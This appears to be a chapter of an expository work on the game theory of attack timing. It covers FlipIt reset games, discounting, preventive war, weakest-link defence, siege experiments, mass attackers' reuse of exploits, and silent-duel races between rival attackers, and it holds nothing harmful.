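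The time between two of the defender's moves is 1/x. The attacker moves during that interval with probability y/x, and the move is equally likely to come at any point in it. On average, an attacker who moves therefore holds the resource for half of the interval. The attacker's share of control is y/(2x), and the payoffs are

defender: 1 − y/(2x) − Cx

attacker: y/(2x) − Ky = y[1/(2x) − K]

The attacker's payoff is simply y multiplied by the number in square brackets. If that number is positive, each takeover is profitable and the attacker will want to make more of them. If it is negative, every takeover loses money and the attacker should stop. The attacker is content with a rate between these extremes only if the number is zero, and this happens when

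x = 1/(2K)

The attacker then makes no profit. Moving more often than the defender would not help either, because many of the extra moves would come when the attacker already had control.

For this to be an equilibrium, the defender must also be content with x. The defender's payoff is highest when y/(2x²) = C, which gives

y = C/(2K²)

The defender's payoff is then 1 − C/K. Van Dijk and colleagues work through the case where C is 1 and K is 1.5. The defender moves once every three weeks and the attacker once every four and a half. The defender controls the resource two thirds of the time and has a payoff of 1/3. The attacker controls it for the other third but spends as much on getting that control as it is worth, so its payoff is zero.

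The victim is therefore poorly protected even when the attacker's profit is zero, because the attacker still has control for a third of the time. With the roles reversed, so that the attacker's moves cost 1 and the defender's cost 1.5, the attacker has control for two thirds of the time and a payoff of 1/3, while the defender's payoff is zero.

The defender can do better by announcing the schedule in advance. If x is even slightly above 1/(2K), the attacker loses from every takeover and gives up. In the example, moving slightly more often than once every three weeks would raise the defender's payoff from 1/3 to almost 2/3. Van Dijk and colleagues show that this is the defender's best policy as long as the defender's moves cost no more than about 1.87 times as much as the attacker's. They recommend keeping the cost of resets as low as possible, for example by running software on virtual machines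 that administrators can quickly replace.

A defender is safer announcing how often it will reset a system than letting the attacker see exactly when. An attacker who also knows the date of the last reset can work out all the others and strike immediately after each one. That attacker has control almost all the time, and the defender must move twice as often, at a rate above 1/K, to make the attacks unprofitable. Real defenders often keep visible schedules. Farhang and Grossklags note in *FlipLeakage* that Microsoft releases security updates on the second Tuesday of each month and Oracle releases them every quarter, with few exceptions in the periods they looked at. They also drop the assumption that a reset removes the attacker completely, so an intruder in their model can start the next attack with some of the work already done.

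If the attacker can see when past resets happened, the defender may do better to vary the intervals between them at random. Van Dijk and colleagues consider a defender who is equally likely to reset at any moment, however long ago the last reset was, so the attacker can't use the timing of the last reset to predict the next. The attacker's best reply is to strike at regular intervals or, if the defender resets often enough, to give up.

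FlipIt gives the attacker no reason to save a capability for later, because control is worth the same at every moment and waiting only reduces the time in control. Its assumption of perfect secrecy is an exaggeration, but many intrusions last a long time. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, found exact discovery times for 150 hacking and malware incidents in a public database. The victims took 198 days on average to notice the intrusion. About a third noticed within 60 days, and the longest intrusion lasted six years. Those incidents date from 2016 or earlier, and the average covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found and reported.

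### Discounting the future

Van Dijk and colleagues value a week of control ten years from now as much as a week today. *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, by Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues, lets both players value the future less, for instance because stolen documents go out of date or because a criminal may expect to be in prison by then. The discount factor is again w.

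Discounting favours the defender in one respect. The defender has control at the start, when it is worth most, and keeps it without paying anything until the first attack. The attacker has to pay for a takeover immediately but receives the benefits gradually. Whether an impatient attacker strikes more often depends on whether taking the resource while it is still valuable matters more than avoiding the cost. If nobody is defending the resource and a takeover costs 0.4, an impatient attacker (w = 0.3) strikes more often than a more patient one (w = 0.6). If a takeover costs 0.7, the impatient attacker strikes less often.

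Discounting can also make a target not worth attacking. Permanent control is worth −1/ln w when it begins. An attacker who would have to spend more than this on a takeover should leave the resource alone, even if nobody ever tries to take it back. The limit is about nine and a half years' worth of control if w is 0.9 per year, and less than a year and a half if w is 0.5. The original game has no such limit because it doesn't discount the future, so permanent control has unlimited value. Merlevede and colleagues consider this a serious defect, since most attackers ignore most systems.

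The attacker's profit need not fall to zero either. Merlevede and colleagues give an example in which each move costs the defender 0.101 and the attacker 0.18. Without discounting, the attacker would make nothing. With a w of 0.99 for the attacker and 0.069 for the defender, there are three equilibria, in which the attacker's payoffs are 0.94, 0.67 and 0.09. (A payoff of 1 would mean permanent control at no cost.) In the first, the defender never moves. In the other two, both players move, but more slowly in the second than in the third. Both do better in the second, but the third is still an equilibrium because neither player would gain by slowing down alone.

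This example works only if the defender cares almost nothing about the future. Most combinations of costs and discount factors give only one equilibrium, and when both players are very patient, the results are close to those of the original game. The zero profit is therefore a reasonable approximation when both organisations are patient, but not when the defender neglects the future.

### States whose lead is shrinking

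A government has a closing window when a rival is catching up with it. If it expects to be weaker in a few years, it may prefer to fight now, and historians call the resulting war a preventive war. Decline alone does not explain such a war, because fighting destroys things that both sides value, and the rising state could offer concessions that leave both better off than a war would. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that this bargain can fail because no higher authority can make a state keep its promises. The rising state may sincerely offer concessions today, but it will have every reason to withdraw them once it is strong.

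Suppose two states share an oilfield that yields $10 billion a year, and both value next year's money at 90% of this year's. The field is worth $100 billion today. The stronger state has an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but from next year its chance will be 40%. The winner would keep the field forever, and a war would cost each side $10 billion.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 80% of $100 billion, which leaves $70 billion after the cost of the war. If it fights next year, it can expect only $30 billion. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer it all of this year's yield, which is $10 billion. From next year, the rising state needs to concede only enough to make war not worth fighting. Those concessions will be worth $30 billion next year, or $27 billion today. The declining state attacks because peace brings it at most $37 billion, less than the $70 billion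 it can expect from fighting now.

Both sides would have preferred peace with the rising state paying $7.5 billion every year. The declining state would get $75 billion in total instead of $70 billion, and the rising state would keep $25 billion instead of the $10 billion it can expect from a war. But the declining state knows that a year later, $3 billion a year would be enough to keep the peace.

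In general, let p be the declining state's chance of winning now, q its chance from the next period onwards, and c the cost of the war to it, in years' worth of the disputed income. War now is worth p/(1 − w) − c. Peace is worth at most 1 + w[q/(1 − w) − c], which is all of this year's income plus the discounted value of what the state could get by threatening war later. War is worth more if

p − wq > (1 − w) + (1 − w)²c

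In the example, the left side is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, and the right side is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11.

Even a small loss of power can satisfy this condition if it happens all at once. The declining state in the example would attack if its chance of winning were about to fall from 80% to below 76.7%. If the war cost each side $50 billion instead of $10 billion, that threshold would fall only to 72.2%, because the higher cost makes fighting now less attractive but also weakens the threats the declining state would rely on later.

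The speed of the change matters much more. If the fall from 80% to 40% took 20 years, at two percentage points a year, the rising state could buy peace every year. A payment of $8.8 billion would be enough in the first year, and smaller payments would be enough after that. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, therefore emphasized shifts in power that are both large and rapid. He argued that the same mechanism explains both preventive wars and preemptive attacks, in which a state strikes first because it fears its opponent is about to.

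Hackers and their targets usually cannot reach a settlement of this kind. A company that doesn't know about a flaw cannot pay a hacker to leave it unused, and a hacker who revealed the flaw to demand payment would risk losing the chance to use it. A state that hopes to avoid a preventive war can at least slow its own rise or accept limits on its weapons, provided its rival can check that it has done so.

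Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory explains why a war starts but not how fighting solves the problem. The oilfield example avoids this difficulty by assuming the winner keeps everything forever. After most real wars the loser still exists and may recover, so the winner may soon face the same decline again. A limited war that only delays a rival's rise is worth less than the $70 billion in the example, so the temptation to start one is weaker.

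Large, rapid shifts may also happen too seldom to matter. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call such economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Economies that grow a few percentage points faster than their neighbours take decades to overtake them, and by the reasoning above, a slow change leaves room for a bargain. Military power can shift faster, for example when a state is about to acquire nuclear weapons.

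### Whether states jump

Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984) found that governments in the past had usually not attacked when they had a temporary advantage. At the time, American strategists were warning of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a first strike. Some feared that the Soviet Union would take advantage of it.

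Germany had an excellent opportunity to attack France in 1905 but did not take it. France's ally Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so it could have done little to help. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949 either, although it was the only country with atomic bombs and expected to lose that monopoly. If the theory of preventive war fully explained how governments behave, both cases should have been among the most likely to end in war.

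Stephen Van Evera defended the theory in *Causes of War* (1999). He argued that windows make war more likely, though not certain, and that they can do this indirectly as well as by tempting governments into a deliberate attack. A declining state may hurry its diplomacy and take greater risks in a dispute because it expects to be in a worse position next time. It also has less reason to accept a compromise that the rising state may later break. If the dispute leads to war, the window may have helped cause it even if neither side appears to have attacked to exploit the window.

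Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 fits the theory well. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength at the end of that year to about 30% by 1944, and an American embargo was forcing Japan to draw down its oil reserves. Germany's behaviour in 1914 is harder to classify. Its generals feared that by about 1917 Russia would be too strong to defeat, which gave them a reason to fight soon. But a government simply looking for the best moment would have gone to war in 1905, when Russia was much weaker than in 1914.

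Lebow and Van Evera can both be right. Suppose a government with a closing window goes to war one time in twenty, and a government without one goes to war one time in a hundred. Nearly all windows would then pass peacefully, as Lebow found, even though each would multiply the risk of war by five. To measure the real effect, historians would need to list windows, including unused ones, and identify them without relying on what happened next. This is difficult because governments act on the windows they believe they have. Van Evera stressed that leaders often misjudge how power is changing, so they may go to war over a window that doesn't exist.

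Lebow's cases are also a weak guide to what criminals or spies will do with an exploit. A government that starts a preventive war may lose its army or its capital, and its leaders have to persuade soldiers, allies and voters to accept the risk. Clop needed nobody's permission to use its MOVEit exploit, and if the attack had failed, it would have lost little more than the exploit and the time spent preparing.

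## The case that a few successes are enough

Some attackers can fail many times and still get what they want, unlike a government that loses a preventive war, which seldom gets a second chance. On 12 October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Brighton hotel where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. The bomb killed five people and injured more than 30, according to RTÉ, but Thatcher survived. Mac Eoin's *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton* quotes the group's statement, which told her that "we only have to be lucky once" and that she would have to be "lucky always".

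### Repeated tries

Let p be the chance that one try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker with a 2% chance per try has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 tries and a 95% chance in 150. A 95% chance of at least three successes takes about 315 tries, fewer than three times 150, because the share of tries that succeed varies less over a longer run.

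Moderate improvements in defence make less difference than one might expect. If the defender cuts the attacker's chance of success per try from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 150 tries falls only from 95% to 78%. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 150, the defender must let through no more than about one try in 2,900 on average.

An attacker's break-even count, the number of successes needed to cover costs, is the cost of the campaign divided by the value of one success. A criminal group that spends $60,000 on an exploit and earns $20,000 from each victim has to succeed three times. If each try has a 2% chance of success, the group has a 58% chance of breaking even with 150 tries and a 95% chance with 315.

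If each try also costs money, the break-even count rises with the number of tries. One try brings in $400 on average, which is 2% of $20,000. If each try costs $200, the group needs 300 tries to cover its costs on average, which raises its break-even count to six successes. If each try costs $400 or more, the group cannot expect to recover the $60,000 however often it tries.

### A defender who must hold every front

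These sums take p as given, but both sides can change it by spending more. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a contest in which the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. They find that the defender's payoff falls to zero if there are many fronts, even if the defender has an advantage on each. Sometimes the defender surrenders without spending anything.

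A simple case shows why. Assume that a side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total that both sides spend there, and that success is worth D to the defender and A to the attacker. If both sides spend up to the point where another dollar would no longer pay for itself, the defender holds any one front with probability

q = D/(D + A)

and holds all n fronts with probability q^n. After subtracting what it spends, the defender has an expected payoff of

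q^n × D × [1 − n(1 − q)]

which reaches zero when n = D/A + 1. A defender with $150 at stake, facing an attacker with $50 at stake, holds each front 75% of the time. With three fronts, it holds all of them 42% of the time and comes out about $16 ahead on average. With four, it spends as much as it can expect to save. Beyond that, it would lose money by always fighting.

Economists call this kind of target a weakest-link network, because the defender loses everything if one part fails. Deck and Sheremeta (2012), in *Fight or Flight?*, give the example of airport security, where screening passengers in Los Angeles does little good if a hijacker can walk up to a plane at a small airport in Arkansas. In a best-shot network, the defender needs to hold only one part, so the attacker has to defeat them all.

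Whether one success is enough can depend on what the attacker wants. A company might keep three copies of its records, each with an independent 20% chance of being breached. A saboteur who wants to destroy the records has to reach all three copies and has a 0.8% chance. A thief needs only one and has a 49% chance. Adding copies therefore makes the records harder to destroy but easier to steal.

Attackers do not always need to spread their effort. In Clark and Konrad's contest, luck plays a large part on each front, and the attacker does best by attacking every front. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) assumes instead that whoever commits more force to a target wins it for certain. In a weakest-link network, the attacker then strikes at most one target, chosen at random, and the defender has to protect all of them because any could be hit. In a best-shot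 network, the attacker has to commit force to every target.

People in laboratory experiments prefer to attack a single target even when that isn't the best plan. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, had volunteers play both contests. The figures below, reported by Kovenock and Roberson, come from an earlier version of that experiment. When greater force always won, attackers hit one random target more than 80% of the time, as the theory predicts. When luck mattered more, their best plan was to attack every target, but they did so less than 30% of the time and hit just one almost 45% of the time.

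### The game of siege

Those attackers choose all their targets at once, but Deck and Sheremeta study an attacker who returns repeatedly, like an army besieging a fort. In each battle both sides secretly choose how much to spend, the higher spender wins, and neither gets its money back. The attacker needs only one victory to win the contest, so the defender has to win every battle. Both sides know the maximum number of battles.

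To find the best strategy, the players reason backwards from the last battle. Suppose again that the prize is worth 150 to the defender and 50 to the attacker. In the last battle, the defender can expect to come out 100 ahead, the difference between the two values, and the attacker can expect to gain nothing. The second-to-last battle is therefore worth only 100 to the defender, because winning it just lets the defender fight the last one. By the same reasoning, the battle before that is worth 50, and any earlier battle is worth nothing. A defender who faces four battles should give up immediately, even though the prize is worth three times as much to the defender as to the attacker.

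In general, the defender should give up if the number of battles is at least D/A + 1, the number at which the defender's payoff reached zero in the earlier example. With fewer battles, the defender should keep fighting with the same average effort, while the attacker's effort should fall with each defeat. If the siege has no fixed end, the defender should surrender at once.

Deck and Sheremeta tested this on 96 undergraduates at Chapman University. Each student played 20 contests under one set of rules, ten as attacker and ten as defender, with a new random opponent each time. The attacker's prize was always 50 laboratory francs, each worth four US cents. The number of battles and the defender's prize varied between groups.

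| Battles | Defender's prize | Defender wins (predicted) | Defender wins (observed) | Defender's average payoff | Attacker's average payoff (predicted) | Attacker's average payoff (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 31% | 41% | −6.7 | 0 | −6.0 |
| 4 | 150 | 0% | 27% | −17.4 | 50 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 0% | 29% | −7.5 | 50 | 11.6 |

A fourth battle helped the attackers, as predicted, and so did a smaller prize for the defender. But in the two versions where the defenders should have given up by spending nothing in the first battle, they did so less than 5% of the time. They lost money by fighting on, while surrender would have left them with zero. Fighting on also took away most of the attackers' profit, which was 3.2 francs in the longer siege instead of the predicted 50.

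Both sides spent more as the end approached, though the theory predicts steady spending by defenders and falling spending by attackers. The students didn't improve with practice. Deck and Sheremeta suggest that they may have enjoyed winning for its own sake or been unwilling to write off what they had already spent. Many attackers also concentrated their spending on one attack. In nearly half of the contests that lasted at least three battles, the largest attack was at least ten times the size of the next largest.

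The experiment supports the claim that repeated tries favour the attacker, but gives less support to the idea that defenders will see this and give up. Deck and Sheremeta ask why real attacks are not more common if long contests favour attackers so strongly. They point out that the attackers in their experiment have unlimited resources, no other targets to choose from and no costs except spending that helps them win.

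### How a small target changes the timing

An attacker who needs only a few successes has less reason to worry about how long the window will stay open. Assume that successes arrive at random at an average rate of s per week, and that the window closes at a constant rate λ. The chance that the next event is a success is s/(s + λ). To reach a target of k successes, the attacker needs this to happen k times in a row, which has a probability of

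[s/(s + λ)]^k

The table below gives this probability for an attacker who makes 50 tries a week, each with a 2% chance of success, and so succeeds once a week on average.

| Successes needed | Average window of 20 weeks (λ = 0.05) | Average window of 10 weeks (λ = 0.1) | Average window of 2 weeks (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 91% | 67% |
| 3 | 86% | 75% | 30% |
| 10 | 61% | 39% | 2% |

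Doubling the average window from 10 weeks to 20 adds four percentage points for an attacker who needs one success and 23 for one who needs ten. An attacker who needs only one success therefore gains much less from a quieter method or a better-hidden flaw.

Discovery also matters less when an attacker needs only a few successes. Suppose the first success alerts defenders, who then close the window in two weeks on average instead of ten. An attacker who needed one success already has it, one who needs three has a 40% chance of getting them all, and one who needs ten has about a 2% chance. Even the short window may be long enough if the attacker can make all the attempts at once, as Clop nearly did with MOVEit.

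An attacker that has had the number of successes it needs can also stop before anyone notices, but whether it will stop depends on its goal. A criminal group that has broken even can no longer be left with a loss if it is discovered, but it still wants another victim because the money from that victim is all profit. A second success may be worth nothing to a saboteur or an assassin. A spy who wants one document can leave after finding it, but one who wants to read a ministry's mail for years has to stay.

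An attacker who needs only one success should sometimes wait longer than one who can benefit repeatedly. In Axelrod and Iliev's die game, an attacker with a Persistence of 0.8 and a Stealth of 0.7 should strike whatever the roll. If that attacker can benefit only once, Stealth is of no use and striking gives up all later opportunities, so the attacker should hold out for a roll of at least 3. Attackers who need few successes have less to fear from what happens after an attack, but they may still want to wait for a better occasion.

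### What an intruder has to get through

The arithmetic also favours the defender, who needs to catch the intruder only once. An intruder who gets into one computer usually has to find the valuable ones, gain access to them and remove or damage something, all without setting off an alarm. If an intrusion has eight steps and the intruder has an 80% chance of getting through each one unnoticed, the chance of getting through all eight unnoticed is only 17%.

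Small improvements in defence then have a large effect. If the defender reduces the intruder's chance at each step from 80% to 70%, the chance of completing all eight steps falls from 17% to 6%. The formula for repeated tries still holds, because p is the chance of completing a whole attack, but p may be much lower than the number of weaknesses suggests.

In *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, Allodi (2018) objects to the common assumption that an attacker needs only one or a few flaws and can choose any of them. The attackers who cut off power in parts of Ukraine first reached only the electricity companies' office networks. They spent many months exploring before they could reach the systems that controlled the grid.

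Allodi represents such an attack with two stages. The first yields a share α of the target's total value, V, for instance from a ransom or a defaced website. The second costs a further C and succeeds with probability p₂, but the rest of the value shrinks at a rate δ during the time t that it takes. The second stage is worth attempting only if

p₂(1 − α)V e^(−δt) > C

In Allodi's example, V is 1,000, C is 200, and p₂ and δ are both 0.8. If the first stage yields 20% of the value, the attacker should go on to the second only if it would take less than about 1.5 units of time. If the first stage yields 60%, the limit is about 0.6 units, and at 75% or more the second stage is never worth the cost. These numbers are illustrative, but they support Allodi's view that protesters and other attackers with few resources will mostly stop after the first stage, leaving the second to states that have suitable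 tools ready or can wait.

The tries may not be independent either. A 2% chance per try could mean that every try has a 2% chance, or that the exploit works 10% of the time in one situation out of five and never in the other four. The chance of at least one success in 150 tries is 95% in the first case but only 20% in the second, because more tries don't help when the exploit can't work on the target.

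Correlation between attempts helps an attacker who needs many successes, though it hurts an attacker who needs just one. The chance of at least ten successes in 150 attempts is about 0.1% if the attempts are independent and about 19% if they are correlated, because an exploit that works on one target tends to work on many. A group such as Clop, which uses one exploit against hundreds of companies running the same program, is therefore likely to gain either very little or a great deal.

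Defenders also learn from failed attacks. The intruder with a 17% chance of getting through all eight steps would have a 60% chance of at least one success in five independent tries. If the defender instead finds the cause of each failure and halves the intruder's chance on the next try, the chance of at least one success is only 29% in five tries and about 30% in an unlimited number. The IRA's claim depends on its chances not falling in this way.

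### Why most people come to no harm

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft, argues that most internet users come to no harm because an attacker who targets people in bulk must make a profit on average, and many methods that would work on a particular victim are not profitable on that scale. If one weak point were enough, attackers should have robbed nearly everybody by now, since most people have a poor password or an unpatched program somewhere.

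For example, a thief might be able to break into one bank account in a thousand by researching the owners' personal lives. If the research costs $1 per person and each break-in yields $500, a campaign against a million people would cost $1 million and bring in about $500,000 from a thousand accounts. The thief would be almost certain to succeed at least once, but would lose about $500,000 overall.

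Attackers can also succeed while most users go unharmed, because a few successes may be enough for them. An attacker who makes 315 tries, each with a 2% chance of success, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least three times, yet on average about 98% of the targets escape.

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) examines how mass attackers behave. Earlier research had found attacks on only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases, which the paper explains by the cost of developing an exploit. An attacker with a working exploit will keep using it until owners have repaired so many machines that a new exploit is worth the expense. A second flaw in the same version of a program exposes no new machines, so the model predicts that attackers will seldom bother with it.

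They tested this on records extracted in July 2013 from the security firm Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They looked at pairs of attacks on the same or similar computers and checked whether the second used the same flaw as the first. It usually did, and a new flaw became more likely than the old one only after about 800 days. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, an earlier version of the study by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, estimated that a complete change of exploits takes three to four years.

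The results for second flaws in the same version were less clear-cut. For server software, attacks on a second flaw were about as common as attacks on a different version. For Internet Explorer, they were more common, but this was due to a single pair of flaws. Allodi and colleagues reasonably count this pair as support for their model, since the flaws were so similar that the second exploit needed hardly any new work.

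Their regression explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked, and they acknowledge that the pattern could have other causes, such as a shortage of people able to write exploits or a poorly working trade in them. The records also describe untargeted attacks from before mid-2013, and the model no longer predicts long delays if new exploits become very cheap. The study is therefore better evidence about how costs restrain attackers than about how slow attackers are today.

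The reuse of old exploits weakens the idea that attackers will find and use every hole. A company can avoid most mass attacks by repairing the few flaws that attackers widely exploit. The reuse also suggests that mass attackers get enough victims from people who never install patches. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that owners can take more than six months to repair 90% of vulnerable machines. If 10,000 machines are exposed at first and owners repair 90% of the remainder every six months, about 1,000 are left after six months, 100 after a year and 10 after eighteen months. An attacker who needs only three victims can start even then.

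### Who needs to be lucky only once

The IRA's boast best describes attackers who can choose among many victims and lose little when they fail. Clop needed some of MOVEit's users to be exposed, but it didn't matter which ones. Once it had the exploit, it could try another company with little extra effort. Any one company could have protected itself with good defenses, but that wouldn't have stopped the campaign.

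The boast is less accurate for an attack on one well-guarded target, such as Thatcher, whom the IRA never managed to kill. There was only one prime minister, so the group could not move on to an easier victim when her guards became more careful. The failed attempt also set the group back. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* recounts that police caught the man who had planted the bomb, and he went to prison. In state papers quoted by TheJournal.ie, Thatcher wrote that talks with the Irish government would have to slow down or stop, so that Britain did not appear to have made concessions because of the bomb.

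A state that wants to sabotage a particular power grid faces the same difficulties, but it may be able to pay for years of failed attempts, and one success during a war could justify them all. Persistence gains it little if the defender finds and repairs the weakness behind each failure. But if the failures go unnoticed, each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, and the formula for repeated tries gives a fair idea of the danger.

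## Why rivals make each attacker strike sooner

An attacker who shares a capability with a rival can lose it without making a mistake, because the rival may strike first and alert the target. Mathematicians began studying such races with the pistol duel. *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels* (2003) quotes an interview in which Blackwell recalled that the question of when to fire came up in conversation at RAND in the late 1940s, and that he and his colleagues worked out the theory in about a day. He then thought of making the guns silent, so that a duellist who had not been hit could not tell whether the other had fired.

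The military versions of the problem were more modern. *A Bomber-Fighter Duel* (Bellman and Blackwell, 1949) studies a fighter that can fire one burst of rockets at a bomber, which defends itself by firing intermittently. RAND's *M. A. Girshick*, a list of a colleague's papers, includes a 1949 generalisation of the silent duel.

### Loud guns and silent ones

Suppose a shot at time t hits with probability t, which rises from 0 at the start to 1 when the duellists meet. In a noisy duel, each duellist hears the other's shot. A duellist who fires first and misses loses, because the opponent can walk up and fire at point-blank range. Firing first at time t therefore wins with probability t and loses with probability 1 − t.

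Each duellist does better to let the opponent fire first before t = 1/2, and to fire first after it. If both planned to fire at 0.7, each would do better to fire at 0.69, then at 0.68, and so on back to 1/2. Both fire at 1/2 because neither gains there by going first or second. *A Single-Bullet Duel with Uncertain Information Available to the Duelists* (Teraoka, 1979) gives the rule for duellists of unequal skill, who both fire when their chances of hitting add up to 1. If one hits with probability t and the other with probability t², they fire at about t = 0.62.

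In a silent duel, nobody fires before 1/3. After that, each duellist picks a moment at random, with a probability density of

1/(4t³)

The density is highest at 1/3 and falls to 1/27 of that level by the end. A duellist has a 62.5% chance of firing before 1/2.

The choice has to be random because any fixed plan would be easy to beat. If a rival always fires at 0.6, the best reply is to fire just before then. The best reply to a rival who always fires at 1/3 is to wait until the end, which means surviving two times in three and then taking a shot that is certain to hit.

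The earliest shot comes sooner in the silent duel than in the noisy one because a miss is less dangerous. The opponent does not hear it, and so fires at the planned moment instead of waiting for a certain hit. Under the random plan, that shot has an average hit probability of one half. A duellist who fires first at time t therefore wins with probability t and loses with probability (1 − t)/2, and these are equal at t = 1/3. Waiting is also less useful in the silent duel, since a duellist cannot hear the opponent miss and then wait until a hit is certain.

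Silence makes the duel less predictable, but each duellist still fires at exactly 1/2 on average. The earlier of the two shots, however, comes at about 0.42 on average, and in about 86% of silent duels at least one duellist has fired before 1/2.

Teraoka also covers duellists who do not know whether their guns are silent. If each gun has a 50% chance of being silent, the earliest shot comes at 3/7, or about 0.43. If one gun is certainly silent and the other certainly noisy, nobody fires before about 0.45, and the owner of the silent gun wins about 10 percentage points more often than the opponent.

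Attackers who know of the same software flaw are probably closer to the silent duel, because they seldom hear of each other's failures. But unlike a duellist, who benefits when the opponent misses, an attacker may be worse off after a rival's failed attack if it leads the target to find the flaw.

### Rivals who know about each other

Kun (2018), in *Silent Duels and an Old Paper of Restrepo*, restates the duel without guns, as a contest in which two players try to succeed at something. Their chances improve with time, and the first to succeed wins a dollar from the other. For attackers, the prize itself often grows as they prepare.

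The criminal group in the earlier example finds one new victim a week, and its window closes at a rate λ of 0.1 per week. With no rivals, it should strike in week 10 and can expect 3.7 victims. Now suppose that a second group has the same exploit and has made the same progress, that each group knows this, and that the first strike closes the window before the other group can act.

If both groups plan to strike in week 10, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 1.8 victims. Either group could expect nearly 3.7 by striking a day earlier, but the other can foresee this and would strike a day before that. The same argument rules out every date after week 0, when neither group has found any victims and so neither gains by striking first.

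Economists use the term "rent" for the profit that a sole attacker would have made, and "rent dissipation" for the loss of that profit through competition. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) gives the same result for two researchers who have the same idea at the same moment and both know it. Neither would spend any time improving the idea before publishing. A third researcher would make no difference, because two are enough to remove all the profit.

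However, the loser of a race often still gets some payoff. In 1985 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. According to Bobtcheff and colleagues' summary, they found that there is always an equilibrium in which competition leaves the firms with equal payoffs, a result known as rent equalisation.

In an invented example, two groups can break into a payment network that its owner will replace in week 20. A group steals $6,000 a week while it is alone inside and $4,000 a week while both groups are inside. Preparation makes the break-in cheaper, so a group that enters in week t spends (12 − t)²/2 thousand dollars. That is $72,000 in week 0, $32,000 in week 4, $18,000 in week 6, $8,000 in week 8 and nothing in week 12.

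We can solve the race by starting with the group that enters second. It has no rival left to beat, so it compares the cost of waiting, $4,000 a week in lost theft, with the saving from waiting, about 12 − t thousand dollars in week t. The two are equal in week 8. If the group enters then, it steals $4,000 a week for twelve weeks and pays $8,000 to enter, for a profit of $40,000.

The group that enters first has the network to itself until the second enters in week 8. It would profit most by entering in week 6, making $42,000 to the second group's $40,000. Each group therefore wants to enter just before the other, which pushes the first entry earlier and earlier, until it reaches week 4. Entering in week 4 instead of week 8 lets a group steal $24,000 while it is alone, but adds $24,000 to the cost of the break-in. If it entered any earlier, it would make less than the second group. Both groups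 therefore make $40,000, and neither cares which of them goes first, just as neither duellist does at t = 1/2.

With no rival, a group would enter in week 6 and make $66,000, which is $26,000 more than it makes with one. Most of that difference comes from having to share the network. The fear of being second brings the first break-in forward by two weeks but reduces profit by only $2,000. How much racing reduces an attacker's profit therefore depends on how much the loser keeps.

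### More rivals and clustered strikes

Adding a third group can delay the first break-in, even though adding a second brought it forward. Suppose that with three groups inside the network, each steals $3,000 a week. The last now enters in week 9. The other two race to be second, and this race ends in week 7, when two weeks of theft at $4,000 a week just cover the extra $8,000 that breaking in earlier costs. The first group can now expect to be alone only until week 7 instead of week 8. Being first is therefore worth less, and the race to be first ends in week 5, a week later than with two groups.

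Now suppose that a third intruder would leave each group with only $1,000 a week. The last group would wait until week 11, and being last would be so unattractive that competition to be second would bring the second break-in forward to week 5. No group would want to enter alone before then, because another week of preparation saves more than $7,000 and a week alone inside brings in only $6,000. Two groups would therefore break in together in week 5.

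*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) studies this bunching in preemption games, where players move early for fear that a rival will move first. In the example, strikes cluster when the third intruder would reduce each group's income by more than the second did. This can happen without any agreement or common signal. Two groups that start using a flaw in the same week may therefore know about each other rather than share a supplier. The attackers who used the same zero-day as UNC2165 in July 2025 would be an example only if they knew about one another.

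Adding a third group can delay the first strike only if more than one attacker can profit. If the first strike closes the window for everybody, the second attacker gains nothing, however many rivals there are, and competition between known rivals still moves the first strike up to week 0.

### Rivals who may not exist

A group with a secret exploit rarely knows whether anyone else has it. An earlier version of *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) credits Kenneth Hendricks with introducing this kind of uncertainty into preemption games in 1992. Hendricks assumed that each firm knew whether it could move first, but not whether its rivals could.

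The same assumption changes the race between the two criminal groups. Suppose that each group thinks the other has the exploit with probability q, and that the first strike still closes the window. In equilibrium, a group with the exploit chooses its date at random, because a rival could strike just before any fixed date. It never waits beyond week 10, which would be too late even for a lone attacker. A group that waits until week 10 gains only if the other group doesn't have the exploit, so its expected gain is (1 − q) × 3.7 victims.

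Every other date that the group might choose has to be equally good, or the group would avoid it. At the earliest of these dates, no rival can have struck yet. The earliest date therefore solves

t × e^(−0.1t) = (1 − q) × 3.7

| Chance that the rival has the exploit | Earliest strike | Median strike | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Week 10 | Week 10 | 3.7 victims |
| 10% | Week 6.1 | Week 7.1 | 3.3 victims |
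| 50% | Week 2.3 | Week 3.5 | 1.8 victims |
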